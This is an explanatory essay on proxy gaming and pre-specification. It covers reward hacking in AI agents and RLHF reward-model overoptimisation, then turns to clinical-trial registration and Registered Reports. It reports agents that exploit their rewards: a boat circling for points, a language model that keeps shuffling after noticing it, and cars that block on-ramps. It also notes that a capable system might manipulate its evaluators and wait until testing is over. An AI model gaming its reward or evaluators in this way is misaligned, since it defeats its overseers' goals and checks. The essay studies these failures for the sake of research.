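# Pre-specifying success criteria to prevent proxy gaming by optimising systems

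## Goals, proxies and the two parties who can game a measure

Proxy gaming means raising a measured score without achieving the result the score stands for. AI researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. One defence is pre-specification, in which the people who set a task write down the result they want, and what would count as reaching it, before they see any measurements. Medical researchers have long done this for clinical trials. It is less clear whether pre-specification works as well against a machine that searches for high scores.

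Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in AI in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

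Finishing the race was the *intended outcome*, the result that the people setting a task want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The points were a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of that outcome. A *success criterion* is a stated rule about which observations count as reaching the outcome, such as "the boat crosses the finish line within three minutes". Clark and Amodei had only what they called an informal goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for high scores, for example how many candidate strategies it compares. A long training run applies much more of it than someone playing for fun. *Pre-specification* means fixing the intended outcome, the measures and the success criteria before anyone knows the results.

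Even when the real goal is clear, it is often hard to train a system on it directly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. A program can detect a win easily, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat similarly, saying that rewards along the way make a task easier to learn but can also change which strategy is best.

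In other cases, the real quantity is unavailable. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, discuss a model for predicting strokes. Its data recorded only who had seen a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, not everyone who had suffered one, so the model largely identified people who use a lot of health care. Sometimes the information does not exist yet when a decision has to be made. As *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out, a journal would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it.

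### If "finish the race" had come first

If the researchers had specified "finish the race" as the test of success in advance, the agent would have behaved the same way, because it learned from the points and the written test would not have changed them. But anyone reading the result could have seen that the agent failed, whatever its score, because the boat never finished.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of this situation. A boat moves one cell at a time around a ring of eight cells, four of them marked with arrows. It loses one point per step and gains three each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A full lap earns 12 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps, and stepping on and off a single arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Both average half a point per step, or 50 points over an episode of 100 steps, so the reward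 does not favour racing over shuffling. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent and called the performance function, which is clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion and comes to zero for the shuffling boat.

The performance function is a success criterion written in advance, and here it detected proxy gaming. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on this puzzle and several similar ones. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm could take into account a score it could not observe.

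*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten agents trained on a version of the same track with net progress as the reward. These agents behaved well, whereas an agent that learns from the points alone finds the shuffle by itself. Replacing the proxy with the outcome therefore works in a toy world, partly because a program can compute progress around a ring at every step.

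Telling the agent the aim in words helps less. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the track into text and let language models steer the boat, at first without stating any aim. GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell shuffle and continued even after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ended with a hidden score of about −9, meaning it went backwards on balance. When told that its objective was to complete laps, it scored 22. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48 without being told the aim.

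Çağatan and Zhao conclude that making the task explicit does not by itself remove the failure. That seems right, but the −9 is odd evidence about gaming, because the same runs earned about −20 on the *visible* reward, when steady shuffling over their 50 steps would have earned about 25. This looks more like confusion than gaming, and the instruction probably helped partly by reducing that confusion.

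### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four mechanisms

Economists and social scientists met the same problem decades earlier. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and took the growth of the money supply as an intermediate target. There are several ways to measure money, and each country picked the one that had so far tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.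 Most people now quote a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Campbell's law is about people more than statistics. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued in the 1970s that the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt that indicator. He added that the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", whereas Goodhart's remark concerned only central bankers' loss of a useful measure. Thomas and Uminsky report that after American education policy made test scores the main basis for judging teachers, teachers and principals in several states altered their students' results. Honest teachers who later took over those students risked dismissal, because scores seemed to fall under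 their instruction. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably had the idea before Goodhart.

Neither law explains why a measure fails under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest proxy values also selects for large errors. Height correlates with basketball skill, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the very tallest. This affects every inexact measure, even when everyone is honest.

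*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which people checked the proxy. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well at the wind speeds it was designed for, but at higher speeds it reads too low, so the old relationship between reading and damage no longer holds.

In *causal* failure, using the measure changes what it measures. Even if a map of wind speeds is perfectly accurate, an official who uses it to site windmills may put so many in one windy valley that they slow the wind and make the map wrong.

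*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the history as doubtful, but the story still illustrates the mechanism.

These mechanisms often occur together, as in the boat example. Points and progress presumably went together among people who were trying to race, but the agent's search led it to a lagoon where they did not, which makes the failure extremal. Whether it was also adversarial depends on whether a program that maximises points counts as having a goal of its own. For pre-specification, that question matters less than the fact that the first three mechanisms can operate when a single, well-meaning person is in charge of the measure, while the fourth requires another person or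 system with its own goal.

### The evaluator and the optimising system

Manheim and Garrabrant call the two sides the regulator and the agent. In their scheme, the regulator knows its goal and sincerely pursues it through an imperfect measure. Real regulators are not always so sincere. Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it. To claim a "success", they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice among the people they regulate. Manheim describes a milder form in companies, where promotions depend on metrics in theory, but managers apply the metrics selectively and use them to justify decisions made on other grounds.

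Two parties can game a measure. One is the *evaluator*, the person or body that chooses the measures, reads the results and makes the decision. The evaluator games a measure by choosing it, or the threshold for passing, after seeing which choice gives the answer they want. This need not be dishonest. Someone who has spent months on a project and sees good results on three of ten measures will find reasons why those three were the important ones.

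The other party is the *optimising system*, meaning anything that searches for actions or outputs that score well, whether a trained model or an organisation. Thomas and Uminsky report that when England's health service set targets for emergency department waiting times, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, made patients wait in ambulances queued outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but the figure was 69 percent when surveyors asked patients. The system games a measure by adapting to it, which it can do even if the evaluator is scrupulous.

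Pre-specification affects these two parties differently. It binds the evaluator directly. Suppose a team less candid than OpenAI's had the same boat-racing agent and a product to sell. It could truthfully announce that its agent beats human players by 20 percent. If the team had recorded beforehand that success meant finishing the race, it could still make the announcement, but anyone who read the record would see that it had switched tests.

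A written definition of success affects the optimising system only when somebody uses it. They can give it to the system, as a reward in training or as an instruction. They can also apply it to what the system did, and then reject the output, retrain the model or decline to release it. The hidden score of Leike and colleagues detects the shuffling boat, but it would have changed what the boat did only if someone had acted on it.

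The choice of what to fix in advance also matters. Campbell discussed an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught children who were behind at school and were paid according to each child's gains on an achievement test. The measure and the payment rule were settled before teaching began. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to items on the final test. They replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal, which was not an absurd reading of the contract. The early commitment had bound the evaluator to a proxy and given the contractors a legal-sounding excuse for gaming it. If the contract had also named the intended outcome, that children should read and calculate better, the parties could at least have argued about whether the test still measured it.

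The same two-sided problem arises when a company has an AI agent handle customer complaints and scores it on the number of tickets it closes. The agent can close tickets without solving the customers' problems, and after a disappointing quarter the company can choose which closures to count.

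## How optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

In a hypothetical example, a team generates 100 draft answers to a question, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The team cares about each draft's quality, V, but the score is U = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is right on average, and nobody is cheating. This is a simple, calculable case of the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

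If a draft's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, each following a standard normal distribution, then scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the top-scoring draft of 100 has an expected score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score, and the top-scoring draft's expected quality is about 1.77. With 10,000 drafts, its expected score rises to about 5.45 and its expected quality to about 2.72.

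More search still produces better drafts, because a draft with a very high score is probably good as well as lucky. But the score also overstates quality by more, with the gap growing from 1.77 to 2.72. The noisier the score, the less the search improves quality. For normal variables, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the goal's share of a high score as Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If the error had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, that share would be a tenth, and the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would score about 7.9 with a quality of only 0.8.

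The score also becomes less useful for ranking the remaining drafts. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. When the variables are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among those outputs falls towards zero, while the average value of the goal keeps rising. They call this case benign, and it remains so when the proxy's error depends on the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error.

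In all these normal cases, expected quality is a linear function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the score increases. Something else must explain why heavy optimisation sometimes makes results worse.

### When a few errors are very large

Suppose the scoring program scores 999 drafts in 1,000 correctly, but a bug adds a bonus of between 0 and 10,000 points to the remaining one. A batch of 100 drafts has a 90 percent chance of containing none with the bonus, in which case the best draft wins. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten drafts with the bonus, and the one with the largest bonus wins whatever its quality.

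| Drafts compared | Winner's expected quality with normal error | Winner's expected quality with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

A team that tried both scoring programs on batches of 100 drafts would prefer the buggy one, but at 10,000 drafts that program would do no better than picking at random.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. When a proxy score is the sum of a light-tailed goal value and a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score most likely comes from a very large error and an ordinary goal value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score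 threshold rises, the average goal value of outputs above it falls back to the average for all outputs, and the gain from selection disappears. If the error is instead light-tailed enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit.

Their main concern is a common safeguard in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different outputs have moved from those of the original model. They hope the reward model will remain accurate if the chatbot's behaviour stays close to the original model's.

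This penalty fails when the error is heavy-tailed. If the total probability of outputs that score above some huge number t is raised to c/t, the average score goes up by at least about c, however large t is, while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the chatbot needs to produce such an output only once in 100,000 answers. Its average reward then rises by at least about 10, although its divergence is tiny and almost all its answers are the same as before.

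Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such errors in two open reward models. When they used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, the scores were roughly normally distributed. Results on random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings that would earn extreme rewards, but the chatbot was so unlikely to produce the best ones they found that exploiting them would require a great deal of divergence for almost no reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the theorem that guarantees good outcomes also requires error and goal to be independent, which the researchers think is false in practice.

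Knowing how heavy the tails are is not enough to predict what optimisation will do, because it also matters a lot whether the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, as they might if the easiest way to get a high score from a reward model were to write something false. The goal then falls all the way to its minimum as the proxy rises, which they call strong Goodhart. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The average goal value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold on the proxy and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold therefore divides the average goal value by 4 when b is 3 and by 16 when b is 5.

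### How reward models behave under pressure

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure these effects carefully in language models. Collecting human judgements of every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold model's scores. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, as in the example of the drafts.

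In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R for the gain in gold score, they fitted two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how steeply the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, or about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

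They explain α partly by the regressional failure and β mostly by the extremal one. In an extremal failure, for example, a proxy that learned from short answers that longer is better keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. The size of the optimised language model made little difference to where the gold score peaked, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

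Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work has found the same pattern in quite different settings. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In a training run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72 percent. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds over-optimisation across RLHF, direct methods and selection among finished outputs.

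Recent work has revised the idea that optimising a proxy produces one standard curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score is wrong but harmless, because it still ranks outputs correctly and selecting the top one works perfectly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possibilities for best-of-n and similar methods. The true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards and saw a rise followed by a drop in 19.3 percent of them. Because the worlds were artificial, that percentage doesn't indicate how often this happens in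 practice, but it does show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to a collapse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of human comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fits well, although plain log M fits almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Either way, the gain grows very slowly. Under the square-root formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent.

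### Why a correlation can vanish

People usually adopt a proxy because it has risen and fallen with the goal in the past. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a *base policy*, a familiar way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would have achieved.

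In one traffic simulation, the goal was to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy was the average speed of vehicles. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps to a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The original correlation was real. A correlation is an average over observed behaviour, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp for good. That behaviour contributed almost nothing to r, so a wrong score for it would have gone unnoticed. Optimisation then moved the cars to this behaviour, which the correlation gave no information about. Laidlaw and colleagues ran tests that included controlling a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to simulated diabetics. In each, the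 proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted optimisation of the proxy ended below the base policy on the true reward.

They also tested a chatbot, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train the chatbot on the large model for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too. Gao's gold model may have the same weakness. Experiments with gold models measure how far a system moves from a better proxy, and the system may be even further from people's actual goals.

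### Limits on optimisation

One way to avoid over-optimising a proxy is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule with a guarantee, based on a geometric picture. Each possible way of behaving corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and the point's coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the system in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, and then it has to slide along the face. The true reward rises as long as the path stays within a right angle of the true reward's direction. When the path turns at a face, it may leave that range, and the true reward then falls.

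The direction of the true reward is unknown, but if the designer knows that it lies within some angle of the proxy, training can stop before any reward within that angle would begin to fall. This provably avoids a drop in the true reward. However, training often stops when it could safely have continued, and on average this lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward. The designer also needs a way to determine the angle.

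A penalty for leaving known behaviour works more gradually. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty behaved much like early stopping. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve, and the curve was no higher. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. That test is small, but by the end of training the model's accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 questions.

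Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different penalty. KL penalties usually compare the actions that two systems would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In the diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often each system ends up in each situation, using a measure called chi-squared divergence (χ²), which punishes rare behaviour more severely. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

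gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

If a system has gained 2 standard deviations on a proxy with r = 0.8, and χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25 instead, the lower bound is −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The penalty helped a great deal. In the traffic simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, human-like driving scored −2.28, unrestricted optimisation −57.38 and the best penalised system −1.15. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised system scored −10.24, only a little better than the base policy's −12.26, while a system trained on the true reward scored −2.65. Staying close to known behaviour rules out good unfamiliar strategies along with bad ones. The penalised systems' scores also depend on using the best penalty strength for each case, which the researchers chose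 by looking at the true reward. A developer who could not measure the true reward would have to guess the right strength.

Quantilizers limit optimisation in a different way. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) sets out the idea. Start from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take. Rank them by the proxy, and choose at random from the top 10 percent instead of taking the very best. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was originally, so the expected harm can be at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If a human would do something disastrous once in 10,000 tries, this system would do it at most once in 1,000. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action might do it every time. (Best-of-n has a similar property: it makes no output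 more than n times as likely.)

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the system acts repeatedly. If each of ten independent choices can make an action ten times as likely, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if there is a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. If the only limit is on how much it can overrate one, then either copying the humans or optimising fully gives a better guarantee.

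Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games. They did better than full optimisation in all three, but somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players in two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more general reason for scepticism about limiting optimisation, which is that it restricts a system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is fine.

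The case for limiting optimisation grows stronger as systems become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an idealised agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting with no knowledge of the world, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents this and produces valuable results, but the designer has to know what that amount is.

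### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a proxy becomes harmful. The outcome of strong optimisation depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, and in particular on how heavy the tails are. Nobody can work out that distribution without a mathematical function for human goals, which are too vague and context-dependent to write down as one. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

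People can often judge whether a particular answer is good without having a formula for good answers. Even if nobody can write the goal down, they can therefore learn about a proxy's errors by judging a sample of outputs and comparing their judgements with the proxy's scores. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method uses outputs with both a proxy score and a true score to estimate the n at which the true reward stops rising. Gao's team also successfully predicted the effects of stronger optimisation from weaker optimisation, using a formula that they fitted up to n = 1,000 and tested up to 60,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit on KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although their theory assumes that those comparisons reflect the true reward, with at most random noise.

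Such estimates are still open to doubt. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, which would make that point easy to find. The theorem seems too strong as stated. If the buggy scoring program is changed so that every bonus is exactly 100 points, the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.3 at 150 drafts, falls to about 0.9 at 2,500, and climbs back to about 1.5 at 10,000, because by then there are several buggy drafts and the one with the highest quality wins. A method that assumes a single turning point could settle on the wrong one.

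Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. The team would have to inspect about 3,000 randomly chosen drafts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one buggy draft. Some failures may not occur at all under weak optimisation. *Embedded Agency* notes that a system capable of manipulating its evaluators may appear only once optimisation is powerful enough, and may have reason to wait until testing is over. Gao's team gives the same warning about extrapolating its own curves.

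So the claim of Maier and colleagues is too strong for goals that people can judge case by case, at levels of optimisation not far beyond those already tested. It is much more plausible for very capable systems and for goals that people cannot judge reliably even in single cases. But if the claim holds there, it undermines one of their own remedies, which is to stop training early enough to leave a safety margin. People cannot tell whether a given limit leaves a margin if they don't know where the breaking point is. Quantilizers and the chi-squared penalty partly avoid this difficulty because they limit harm relative to known behaviour, but people then need good grounds for trusting that behaviour.

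Divergence is much easier to detect after it has happened than to predict. The team with the buggy scoring program would have to read thousands of random drafts to find the bug, but if it scores 10,000 drafts and reads the winner, that draft will almost certainly be one that triggers the bug. To recognise this, the team needs a standard of quality that does not depend on the score. A definition fixed in advance provides one, although, as with the racing boat, it does not weaken the optimisation pressure. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, a team with only the proxy would have released the model from step 600, but if it had also checked the gold score, it would have gone back to step 240.

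## Fixing the criteria before the results are known

Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. It compares patients who took the drug with patients who took a placebo on ten outcomes, such as blood pressure, pain and days in hospital. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Each comparison therefore has a 95 percent chance of showing no significant difference. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none of the ten shows a significant difference is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one does. The company can then claim that this outcome was the one it had planned to test from the start.

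Half of these accidental differences would make the drug look harmful, so a company looking for a benefit has about a 22 percent chance of finding one by accident. The chance is lower if the outcomes are related, because two measures of blood pressure, for example, tend to agree. It is higher if the company measures more outcomes, or is free to combine them, split patients into subgroups or stop the trial when the results look favourable.

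This is best-of-n selection again, except that the evaluator is choosing among measures instead of drafts. If readers knew that the company had made ten comparisons, they could require each to pass at 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, which would bring the chance of any false positive back to about 5 percent. But if the company publishes only one comparison, readers don't know that they should correct anything. Medical researchers usually prevent this problem by naming a *primary outcome* before the trial starts. A company that does the same can measure as many other things as it likes, and the error rate on the primary outcome stays at 5 percent.

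### Heart trials before and after registration

In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare a trial's outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 30 large trials published before 2000 with 25 published from 2000 onwards. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, funded all of these trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, but none of the earlier ones had. The treatment showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57 percent) and 2 of the later ones (8 percent).

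Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, their teams could have reported that measure as the main result, and Kaplan and Irvin think the later success rate might then have looked much like the earlier one. Some of those benefits could be real, because if each trial had tested a dozen independent outcomes and none of the treatments worked, chance would have produced a favourable result in only six or seven of the 25.

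Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help. NHLBI staff were directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some other explanations for the decline. About 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments were not being compared with more effective alternatives. Companies supplied money or medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. Even so, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

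The later trials also used fewer physical measurements, such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, as primary outcomes. On a rough count of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about half of the earlier trials did so, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Treatments usually change such measurements more easily than they prevent deaths. But among trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, the number finding a benefit still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes doesn't explain the decline.

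Large trials often fail to find a significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 very large trials. Free choice of outcomes probably accounts for some of the gap between 57 and 8 percent, but this comparison can't show how much.

### Outcome switching

A register restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with what they publish. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any change. For each of the 67 trials, the team found the plan written before the trial began and checked whether the published article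 reported the outcomes it specified.

The trials' researchers had specified 97 primary outcomes and correctly reported 76 percent of them. They had also specified 818 secondary outcomes, about 12 per trial, and reported 55 percent. They reported another 365 outcomes that were not in their plans, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues accepted any declared change, since there are often good reasons to amend a plan, but the researchers declared only 14 percent of their new outcomes. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent) had discrepancies that needed correcting.

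The 87 percent includes trials with missing secondary outcomes as well as swapped primary ones, and the team did not judge whether the changes mattered. It therefore doesn't show that most of these trials reached wrong conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies that gives a better idea of the harm. In the median study, 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that measured the effect on statistical significance, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

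The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results still held. Outsiders could use the public plans to find the discrepancies, but editors often declined to correct the articles. Checking each trial also took one to seven hours, more time than most readers will spend.

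### Registered Reports

Psychologists adopted preregistration later than medical researchers. Psychologists who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. They still have a reason to want a positive result, because journals usually decide what to publish after seeing the findings. A *Registered Report* removes that reason, because reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to accept the study before anyone knows the results.

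Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, and this may have hidden a drop in false positives. The researchers also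 counted a preregistered hypothesis only if they could match it to a result in the article, so failed hypotheses that authors dropped did not lower the success rate. Authors often depart from their plans in other ways. In an analysis of 92 published studies reported in The Transmitter's newsletter *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 had fully followed their preregistration.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, provides an unusual check because, if those powers do not exist, only about 5 percent of tests should give significant results. *Registered reports*, an analysis of papers from this field, found that 28.4 percent of the tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4 percent in Registered Reports, a figure whose margin of error includes 5 percent. *Study preregistration* (2026) made a similar comparison using a parapsychology registry and found significant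 results for 16 percent of preregistered hypotheses and 46.6 percent of the others. Sixteen percent is still about three times the rate expected by chance. Preregistration may have removed much, but not all, of the researchers' freedom to choose results, though flaws in the experiments could also explain the excess.

### Weak theories and a retracted paper

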